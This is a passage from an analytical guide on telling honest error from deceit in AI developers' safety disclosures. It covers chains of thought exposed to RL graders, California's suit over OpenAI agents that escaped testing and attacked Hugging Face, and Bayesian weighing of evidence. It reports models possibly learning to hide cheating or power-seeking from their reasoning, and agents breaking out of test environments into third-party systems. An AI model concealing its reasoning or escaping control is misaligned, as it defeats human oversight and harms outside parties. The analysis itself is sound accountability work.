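Raw data is also easier to fake here than in medicine. A language model can write 200 plausible transcripts in minutes, without the clumsy copying that Carlisle looked for. To make later changes detectable, the developer can publish a hash of the results file on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing the file produces a different code. The developer could still fake the file before calculating the hash, so someone should also rerun a random sample of the questions on the same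 version of the model.

### Anthropic's exposed chains of thought

Developers sometimes report their own faults before anyone challenges them. The analyst should scrutinize such a report as closely as an excuse, by finding out who discovered the fault, how soon the developer made it public, which earlier claims it undermines and whether it happened again.

Several of these reports concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, software scores each attempt (or "episode"), and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers generally try to keep the model's chain of thought hidden from the scoring software. If the software marks a model down for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Its reasoning would then look cleaner but be less useful as a warning.

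Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given scoring code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. If the code checked only whether the task was finished, access to the reasoning would have made no difference. But in some cases the code was a preference model, which judges quality more broadly, and Anthropic accepted that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning. It didn't know whether the effect was significant.

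The same error had affected two models that were already public, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and there were other errors like it.

| Model | Where Anthropic disclosed it | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (an earlier, separate error) | Its system card | Under 0.01% |
| Mythos Preview, with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also affected | Risk update, April 2026 | About 8% |
| Opus 4.7 | Its system card | 7.8% |
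| Opus 4.8 | Its system card, May 2026 | About 0.1% |

The figure for the earlier error comes from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Redwood Research adds that the reasoning of Opus 4, released in 2025, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't yet decided how strictly to avoid this.

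The April disclosure undermined a claim Anthropic had made only two months earlier. In its February risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to appear in any particular way. The April report repeats the sentence almost word for word for Mythos Preview, but adds "generally". Anthropic explained the error in the same paragraph instead of weakening the claim without comment, so an attentive reader would learn why the wording had changed.

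In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card saying that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Mowshowitz lists "4.5" among the models affected by the error, while Anthropic's April report names only the two 4.6 models. If Mowshowitz is right, the December statement was false. The analyst should check the Opus 4.7 card before accusing anyone, because a commentator summarising 232 pages can also make mistakes.

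Opus 4.7 came out shortly after Mythos Preview and had a nearly identical percentage, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it before fixing the fault. Opus 4.8 is a better test of the fix. The percentage fell from about 8% to 0.1%, as one would expect if Anthropic had found and fixed the main cause. But Anthropic attributed the remaining 0.1% only to "technical errors", so readers can't tell whether part of the old fault survived or a new one appeared.

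### OpenAI's disclosure and its outside reviewer

In its critique of Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided Anthropic's mistake of letting graders, the language models that score attempts during training, read models' chains of thought. OpenAI then disclosed that some of its own graders had been able to read the chains of thought of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had seemed to avoid the mistake partly because nobody had yet searched its past training runs.

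Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded its models' chains of thought during training. OpenAI built a program to detect such grading and ran it on old training runs. It then showed Redwood Research a draft post about its findings and edited it to answer the reviewer's most important questions.

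OpenAI argued that the exposure had done little harm. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the measure again showed no effect. Repeating the training comes close to the test that Volkswagen's excuse failed, but OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

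The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the fault had raised. The reviewer was still worried about rare events. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down only those attempts, that would be 1.5 attempts in every 100,000, far too few for OpenAI's measurements to detect. (The review's figure of 1.5 in 10,000 is ten times too high.) There may still have been enough training for the model to learn to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. Readers can't judge that without knowing how much training took place, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons.

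The reviewer also judged the post by three standards. If readers assume every gap has an innocent explanation, the post looks very reasonable. If they give no credit for claims without published evidence, it looks somewhat worse. If they assume OpenAI chose what to report to persuade them, it is "absolutely not convincing". An analyst should say which standard a finding rests on, since the same disclosure can pass one and fail another.

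### The contractor chats

Anthropic did more damage to its earlier claims in its report of 14 August 2026. It revised February's risk rating because its contractor platforms had run without biological-weapons filters, and it published the report about four months after that gap in filtering ended in April.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of Anthropic's report, calls the rating change a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic's report is 186 pages long and most of the press coverage focused on a different rating. But Anthropic stated the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change, which is more than many corrections include.

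The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and had used the models for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

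The Next Web doesn't report who found the larger gap. The tip and the end of that gap both date from April and concern the same platforms, so investigating the tip may have uncovered the gap. This is a guess, but if it's right, Anthropic deserves less credit, because a company that looks for its own faults shows more care than one that finds them while handling a complaint.

Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" exist. This inference is right, but awkward for the company because it also applies to the rest of the report.

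### What a confession is worth

People usually trust an admission that hurts the speaker, and this is justified up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that honest companies publish 60% of the embarrassing faults they find and deceptive ones publish 15%. A deceptive company is then a quarter as likely as an honest one to disclose such a fault, so a disclosure would lower a 10% suspicion of deceit to about 3%.

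The likelihood ratio changes if the fault was likely to come out anyway. A deceptive company would want to disclose such a fault before others did, so it might publish 50% of them. The ratio then rises to 0.83, and the suspicion of deception falls only from 10% to 8.5%. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's unfiltered platforms, and an outsider had already sent in one tip. California's ban on misleading safety statements gave the company another reason to correct February's rating. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about the exposed chains of thought, however, because outsiders can't see what the scoring software reads during training. Those disclosures are therefore better evidence of good faith.

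A company may also admit a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one. A search that was too narrow explains Anthropic's disclosures about Opus 4.6 better than this tactic does. Anthropic first disclosed an error in under 0.01% of episodes without mentioning one that affected about 8%, which could look like a decoy, but it disclosed the larger error soon afterwards without any known pressure to do so.

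Readers can also test a confession by looking at what the company still withholds. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal records. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the section it reviewed was largely faithful. It also objected that Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and could have published a less detailed version instead. Anthropic printed these criticisms and called them fair, but still left the incident out. A model is a doubtful judge of its own maker, as the review acknowledged, but this one had no obvious reason to invent a criticism.

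A developer can also admit a fault without reconsidering the conclusions it affects. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. If "negative" meant that the model couldn't do the work, as seems likely, the error favoured Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), updated to allow for the changes Anthropic expected to make, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic conceded several objections in the August document but left its conclusions unchanged. The analyst should therefore note whether the developer revised its verdict as well as correcting the error. Anthropic changed its verdict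 after the filter gap, but kept its rating of alignment risk at "very low" after the exposed chains of thought. The second decision is easier to defend because, as Redwood Research points out, Anthropic's case relied little on reading the models' reasoning.

Repetition weakens the defence of honest error, even when the company reports every instance. Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first technical error, and that inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring software received would probably have revealed the larger one. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,200. Redwood Research guessed that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and building a reliable process to prevent it a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' estimates,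 and the inspector would have had to know what to look for. But Anthropic had already found one such error and had reason to tell its inspectors about it, which makes negligence a better description of the 8% error than honest error.

The same check would probably have missed the later fault in Opus 4.8. The fault affected about 0.1% of episodes, so a sample of 100 had only about a 10% chance of including one, and Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Redwood Research suggested using a program to alter the reasoning, leave the rest of the attempt unchanged and test whether the score changes. OpenAI's scan of its old training runs has since shown that a developer can search for such exposures automatically, so the next company to report one will find it harder to argue that nobody could have caught it sooner.

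## Finding out who knew what inside the company

Whether a wrong claim was a lie depends on what the people who made it believed at the time, which a published figure doesn't show. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's false explanations, but it took a criminal case to establish what its employees had known. Most disputes over AI disclosures end before anyone establishes what the developer's employees knew.

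Honest error is harder to tell from lying in a large company, because many people contribute to a system card and an engineer may know something that never reaches the person who writes the summary. "The company knew" can mean that the chief executive knew, or that one employee had seen an odd line in a log. To support an accusation of lying, the analyst needs evidence about someone who wrote or approved the claim, or who supplied the facts behind it.

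### Setting statements beside knowledge

The most useful tool is a dated table that puts each public statement next to what people inside the company demonstrably knew that day. To build one, the analyst should:

1. Copy each public statement word for word, with its date and the name of whoever wrote or approved it.
2. List the internal records that bear on it, such as messages, test logs and earlier drafts, with their dates and recipients.
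3. Compare each statement only with records from the same day or earlier.
4. Note where each entry comes from, since a company's own admission is worth more than an allegation in a lawsuit or an unnamed person's remark to a reporter.
5. Write "not shown" where there is no record, because a missing record doesn't prove that nobody knew.

For the invented weapons test, the table might look like this:

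| Date | Public statement | Internal record | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | None | The marking program gives 52% | Test team |
| 8 March | None | An engineer writes that the marks look wrong | Test team and manager |
| 10 March | The system card reports 52% | Nothing new | |
| 14 March | The card still reports 52% | The team finds 28 correct answers marked wrong | Test team and manager |
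| 30 March | The company corrects the score to 66% | Nothing new | |

The engineer's message of 8 March is the best evidence of what the manager knew at publication on 10 March. It shows that the manager knew there was a serious chance the figure was wrong, which makes publishing it reckless. If the engineer had told only a colleague, the manager might have been entirely sincere. The record from 14 March looks the most damaging because it states the fault outright, but it can't show that the manager lied on 10 March, since it was made four days later.

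The later record does help in judging how the company handled the correction. The manager knew from 14 March that a figure on the company's website was false, and the company left it there for 16 days. The team might reasonably have needed a few of those days to check its work. An analyst can criticise the delay without claiming that the original statement was a lie.

Drafts are especially useful evidence of who knew what. If a draft reports 66% and the final version reports 52%, somebody changed the number, and the drafts often show who. A log of who opened a file is weaker evidence, since people open files without reading them.

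### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a formula for facts that a party believes but doesn't know at first hand. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that:

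- it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- it tested them in secure environments, strong enough to stop them from doing damage outside
- it had appropriate safeguards throughout development.

These are the state's summaries, and the introduction to the complaint neither quotes nor dates the original statements. The analyst should find OpenAI's own words, and when it published them, before filling in the table. The wording matters because "We monitor every test" is a claim of fact that a single unmonitored test would disprove, while "we aim to monitor our tests" is much harder to disprove. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one place to look, because Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of failing to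 build the continuous monitoring the framework called for.

The state says events in July 2026 proved the assurances misleading. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which should have stayed inside a test environment, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an autonomous AI agent in its systems, and a joint disclosure on 21 July attributed the break-in to OpenAI's models.

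OpenAI has admitted much about the weeks before the attack. In an August technical report, it said the behaviour that led to the break-in began more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* adds that OpenAI teams saw agents misbehaving in late May and failed to raise the alarm.

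The number of other incidents comes only from the state. The state writes in its complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI made that admission in private, so outsiders can't check how it defined a loss of control. Bonta gave reporters a slightly different description. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), quoting CNBC, reports that he described 80 incidents "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites". If that is accurate, all of them reached other people's systems, which is more serious than an agent breaking a rule inside a closed test.

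The table for this case has large gaps.

| Date | Public statement | Internal knowledge by that day | Source of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the July attack | Tests run under strict control and constant oversight (the state's summary) | From late May, some teams had seen agents misbehaving | OpenAI's August report |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had made the connection a day earlier | OpenAI's August report |
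| Late July | OpenAI has identified no other activity of similar severity or scale | Not shown | |
| 16 November | OpenAI's effort has been "extensive and transparent" | OpenAI had told the state of more than 80 losses of control | The state's complaint |

The first row matters most for the charge of deceit. If OpenAI gave an assurance about constant oversight in June, some of its employees already had reason to doubt it. But the people who saw the agents misbehave failed to raise the alarm, so whoever wrote the assurance may not have known about the misbehavior. An assurance given before May would be even harder to call a lie, unless there were earlier warnings.

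The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, which leaves open whether anyone at the company saw them. Seeing a sign and doing nothing could be reckless, while missing it is at worst negligent. A group of state attorneys general had made a milder charge in August, in the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" environment was secure and isolated. If they are right, the company had a poor basis for its assurances but may have believed them.

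The second row favours OpenAI, which went public the day after it understood what had happened. But accounts of how it found out appear to conflict. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the August report, says that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Both could be true if Hugging Face's message supplied the link, and a dated copy of that message would show whether it did.

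To judge the late-July statement, we would need to know when OpenAI discovered each of the 80 or more incidents. It may have found most of them by searching old records after the attack, as Anthropic did when it reviewed 141,006 runs. In that case, the incidents show that OpenAI's control was weaker than it had said, but not that it knew this at the time. If staff had logged dozens of them by July, the statement looks worse, though it could still be literally true because OpenAI denied only activity "of similar severity or scale".

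Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the two counts use the same definition, more than 50 incidents had not been made public. OpenAI may have disclosed selectively, or it may have judged the rest too minor to publish. The state wanted details to find out which, and says it didn't get them. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI sent "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

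Withholding documents is weak evidence of guilt, since lawyers routinely resist broad demands. Headwaters Wire dates one subpoena to 30 September, less than seven weeks before the suit, a short time to collect records of more than 80 incidents. But OpenAI's communications with other organisations can't show what its staff were telling each other.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a longer statement in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively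 with the Attorney General and would keep doing so.

The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In the same month as California's suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same state law (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). If several competent companies had the same failure, OpenAI's staff may well have sincerely believed that their tests were secure.

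But the reply is mostly about what OpenAI did after the attack, and the company is accused of misleading the public before it. Timing also limits the evidence against the company. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. The pause suggests that managers were worried by September, but it isn't evidence of what they believed in June.

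### Florida's claim about internal warnings

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. In his office's announcement of the suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accused the company of concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings".

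That would be strong evidence of deceit if Florida could prove it. Someone who suppresses a warning must first have received it, so the warning would show what that person knew. The analyst needs the warning's date, author and recipient, and the reassuring statement that followed, to enter it in the table. The recipient's reply also matters, because a manager who asked for more tests and then rejected the warning with reasons did not suppress it, even if the warning later proved right.

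In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office pleads "upon personal knowledge" about the defendants' public statements and upon information and belief about everything else. Its account of what OpenAI knew therefore still needs proof.

Florida does have a few internal records. It quotes private diary entries that became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 2017 entry Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote that "[we] cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". The diary is the kind of record the table needs, because Brockman wrote it at the time and for himself. But the fragment could mean that he planned to abandon a public commitment, or that he was reluctant to make a promise he might not keep. It also concerns the company's structure, so it is poor evidence about a safety claim made years later.

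Florida also quotes a New Yorker article in which a board member describes Altman as "unconstrained by truth". This is evidence of character from someone who may have had a dispute with him. Even if the description is fair, it doesn't show what Altman knew about any particular claim. No court is known to have ruled on Florida's allegations.

### Why a ruling may leave the question open

A court could rule against OpenAI in either state without deciding whether anyone lied. California's Unfair Competition Law is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state's Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that a business practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the business didn't know that its statements were false. California accuses OpenAI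 of "knowingly" testing dangerous models, but it could win its claim about misleading statements without proving that OpenAI knew they were false.

The law works this way to protect the audience, since a false assurance can harm a customer who relies on it even if the company believed it. Intent may still affect the penalty, which can reach $2,500 per violation for each defendant, because wilfulness is one factor judges consider. Florida's consumer law also lets the state win without proving intent, and the state can collect civil penalties from a business that merely should have known its conduct was deceptive.

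A victory for OpenAI would be just as hard to interpret. The court might decide that the assurances were too vague to mislead anyone, without deciding whether the people who made them were sincere. Or the parties might settle without OpenAI admitting anything. The documents made public during the case may be more useful to an analyst than the verdict.

Investors who sue for securities fraud can't demand the company's internal records until they meet the much stricter *Tellabs* test, which requires deceit to look at least as likely as any innocent explanation. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true, considers them together and compares the explanations. "At least as likely" means a probability of at least 50%. If the base rate of deceit were 10%, the facts would need a combined likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 50%, though judges don't calculate this way.

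The *Tellabs* case shows how such an inference can succeed. Investors said that Tellabs, a telecommunications equipment maker, had kept announcing strong demand for its main product while sales were collapsing. When the case returned to the federal appeals court in 2008, the judges said the product was so important to the business that they found it very hard to believe no senior manager involved in those statements knew the truth.

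The appeals court also refused to add together what everyone in the company knew. It looked instead at what was known by the officials who made or approved a statement, or supplied information for it. The court gave a hypothetical exception in which General Motors announces that it sold a million vehicles in a year when it sold none. Nobody would need to name the guilty official, because any executive senior enough to approve the announcement would know it was false.

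California's suit isn't a securities case, so *Tellabs* doesn't govern it, but its reasoning is a useful test of intent. OpenAI's alleged assurances are a much less clear-cut case than the General Motors example. An executive could plausibly be unaware of odd behaviour in one research environment, particularly when the teams that saw it didn't report it. If internal messages showed that reports of the May activity had reached the people who approved the assurances, the inference of deceit would be much stronger.

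### Who exposes corporate fraud

Lawsuits usually start after somebody else has noticed a problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
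| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Stock analysts, short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) and others accounted for the rest. Employees uncovered more cases than either the auditors or the securities regulator, whose job it was to look. Employees had the best access to information, but using it often hurt their careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

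Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where fraud often cheats the government, American law lets a whistleblower keep part of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, so the reward might not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows who would have been best placed to expose the others.

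SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers but offers them no comparable reward. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster explains that a frontier developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower every month.

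Since SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, an employee who reports a falsified weapons test should be protected, but one who reports an inflated coding score probably isn't, at least under this law. The law also doesn't list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, so it would not have covered LeCun's remarks to a newspaper about Llama 4 even if their subject had qualified. This is a significant gap because the media exposed 13% of the frauds in the study.

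The law also creates dated records that could fill in the table. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A large developer must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months. State officials could compare a June summary with what the company told the public that month. But not every loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, so some of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control may not appear in the incident reports.

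### Access without a lawsuit

Companies sometimes agree to let outsiders see inside. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two research groups enough access to write their own accounts. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* identifies them as METR and Redwood Research. Their reports came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

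Investigations like these tend to explain what the agents did better than what the staff knew. OpenAI wrote that its report focused on technical lessons and that it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. The review is more likely to establish who saw the warnings in May and whom they told. OpenAI should publish at least a dated summary of that review, with job titles in place of names if necessary.

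Anthropic went further in October 2026, when METR placed staff inside the company with the right to publish. Someone present before a system card comes out can record what the team believed then, whereas a later investigator must rely on memories and surviving files. But METR's staff can help answer questions of intent only if they can read drafts and internal messages. If they saw only test results, they would know little more about intent than other outsiders.

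Redaction limits what readers learn from such access. A blacked-out passage may protect a trade secret or a dangerous method, but it may also hide the only message that shows who knew. Reviewers can reduce this problem by stating how much the company removed, why, and whether the missing material would change their conclusions. METR's earlier reviewers similarly stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing from their report. Embedded staff may also grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, or soften criticism to keep their access.

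Mills (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that, on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. Outside inspection can also show that a company knew less than it should have. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, but Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, under a law its governor signed in July 2026. Because these audits will happen whether or not there has been a scandal, an auditor's visit will not imply an accusation. The audits' value will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in Gujarat, and on whether the auditors can see internal messages as well as finished reports.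 If a developer deletes its drafts and test logs after each release, even a determined auditor will be unable to reconstruct what its staff knew, so developers should start preserving these records well before 2028.

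## Weighing the evidence and wording a finding

Most investigations of a wrong claim end with several weak clues and no document showing who knew what. The analyst has to judge how much the clues prove together, then word the finding no more strongly than that evidence supports.

### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them, and it is simplest in odds. If 10 of every 100 misstatements of some kind are deliberate, the odds of deceit are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

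odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Odds of 3 to 1 are 3/4, or 75%.

In the invented weapons test, suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 9 and then learns three things about the company. The percentages are again illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance if deliberate | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deceit so far |
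|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company changes the figure on its website without a note | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Its explanation fails when outsiders test it | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 43% |
| It won't let a government institute inspect the saved answers in confidence | 60% | 15% | 4 | 75% |

The three ratios multiply to 27, which moves the odds of deliberate misreporting from 1:9 to 3:1. Even at those odds, one in four companies in this position would not have misreported deliberately.

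The result also depends heavily on the prior probability that such a misstatement is deliberate. The same evidence raises a prior of 1% to 21%, and a prior of 30% to 92%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, and often they aren't. A company's lawyers, worried about a lawsuit, might have told staff to say nothing about the test. That instruction could produce both the unexplained edit and the refusal to allow an inspection. Among 100 companies that did nothing deliberate, 20 make an unexplained edit and 15 refuse an inspection. If the two were unrelated, about three companies would do both, but if cautious lawyers caused both, it might be ten. Among 100 deceptive companies, the number doing both might rise from 36 to 45. The pair of clues is then 4.5 times as likely from a deceptive company, instead of 12 times, and the final probability of deception falls from 75%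 to 53%.

Small errors in the ratios also compound. If each of the three ratios is a third too high, the correct product is about 11, and the probability is 56%.

An analyst who collects only red flags will also overstate the case for deception. Suppose the same company had earlier disclosed an embarrassing fault that nobody else could have found, and that a deceptive company would be a quarter as likely as an honest one to do so. Including that disclosure lowers the probability of deception from 75% to 43%.

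Comparing a liar only with a careful team overstates the case for deceit, because careless teams also edit pages without a note and misdiagnose their own bugs. Suppose that of every 100 misstatements, 10 are deliberate, 30 come from careless teams and 60 from careful ones. The evidence is 27 times as likely from a liar as from a careful team, but only three times as likely from a liar as from a careless one. The odds of deceit, carelessness and careful error are then 27 to 27 to 6, so deceit and carelessness are equally likely, at 45% each.

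With so many guesses involved, a single percentage gives a false impression of precision. It is more useful to publish the base rate above which deceit becomes more likely than not. With a combined ratio of 27, that threshold is 3.6%, and it rises to 9% if the edit and the refusal share a cause. Readers can then judge whether the share of misstatements that are deliberate is that high.

### Where starting odds could come from

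Accounting has the best data. Companies that find a serious mistake in their published accounts issue a restatement, and researchers have tried to sort these by cause. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, proposed a simple rule. They classed a restatement as an irregularity, meaning intentional misreporting, if at least one of these was true:

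- the announcement used some form of the word "fraud" or "irregularity"
- the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Department of Justice was investigating
- there was another inquiry into the accounts, for example by a forensic accounting firm that the company had hired.

*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 26% of the restatements were classed as irregularities and the rest as errors.

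Hennes and colleagues checked the rule against later lawsuits and share prices. Most of the irregularities led to class-action lawsuits alleging fraud, while only one of the errors did. Share prices fell by 14% on average when a company announced an irregularity, and by 2% when it announced an error. The rule clearly separates two kinds of event, but investors and their lawyers read the same announcements as the researchers, and a company that uses the word "fraud" invites both a lawsuit and a sell-off. The lawsuits and price falls are therefore weaker evidence about intent than they seem.

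The rule can also miss frauds that a company first presents as mistakes. Karpoff and colleagues describe Professional Transportation Group, a trucking business that had faked sales. In May 2000 it corrected its accounts and blamed staff resignations and a new data-processing system. In November it announced a second correction, removed its chief executive and filed for bankruptcy. The SEC took its first action almost three years later. A researcher who had read only the May announcement would probably have recorded an honest error.

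Other ways of counting give very different shares. Karpoff and colleagues found that only about 11% of the restatements in the government database that Hennes and colleagues used led to fraud charges. Marlene Plumlee and Teri Yohn relied on companies' own explanations for 3,744 restatements from 2003 to 2006 and classed 3% as intentional. The shares differ partly because Hennes and colleagues left out restatements that didn't affect profit, and perhaps also because companies have little reason to describe their own conduct as intentional.

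The base rate can also change quickly. Scholz (2008), in *The Changing Nature and Consequences of Public Company Financial Restatements*, found that fraud was a factor in 29% of restatements in 1997 but only 2% in 2006. Over that period, yearly restatements rose from 90 to 1,577. The number involving fraud rose only from about 26 to about 32, although later enforcement cases may have added to the 2006 figure. The share fell because companies were correcting far more ordinary mistakes.

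Some rival research questions how much misreporting has to do with motive. Gillette, Jayaraman and Zimmerman (2017), in *Accounting Restatements*, argue that many companies, especially small and unprofitable ones, sensibly spend little on accounting and make more mistakes as a result. The researchers measured this spending indirectly, by counting spelling errors in annual reports and the days left before the filing deadline. Among 38,185 annual reports, companies in the bottom tenth on this measure had a 7.3% chance of a restatement the following year, compared with 5.7% in the top tenth.

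That gap is modest, and the finding on irregularities matters more. Signs of a motive to cheat, such as weak profits and high debt, helped to predict irregularities, but they were no longer statistically significant once Gillette and colleagues controlled for accounting resources. Resources didn't independently predict irregularities either, so the data can't cleanly separate the two explanations. The researchers also suggest that weak accounting makes fraud more tempting, because managers are less likely to be caught. An under-resourced team is therefore a reason to take the innocent explanation more seriously, but it doesn't rule out deceit.

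The same measures could be useful for AI disclosures. Typos and missed deadlines can't be used in a sign test, but they suggest how carefully a team works. A serious error in a system card full of broken links and wrong footnotes is more likely to be carelessness than the same error in an otherwise spotless one. Spelling is a poorer guide than it was in annual reports from before 2014, because a language model can now correct it in seconds.

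In science, by contrast, deliberate cases appear to outnumber honest errors. In *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012) reviewed all 2,047 biomedical articles listed as retracted in PubMed and attributed 67.4% to misconduct and 21.3% to error. The misconduct figure includes plagiarism and duplicate publication, which don't make a result false. Fraud or suspected fraud accounted for 43.4%, about twice the share for error.

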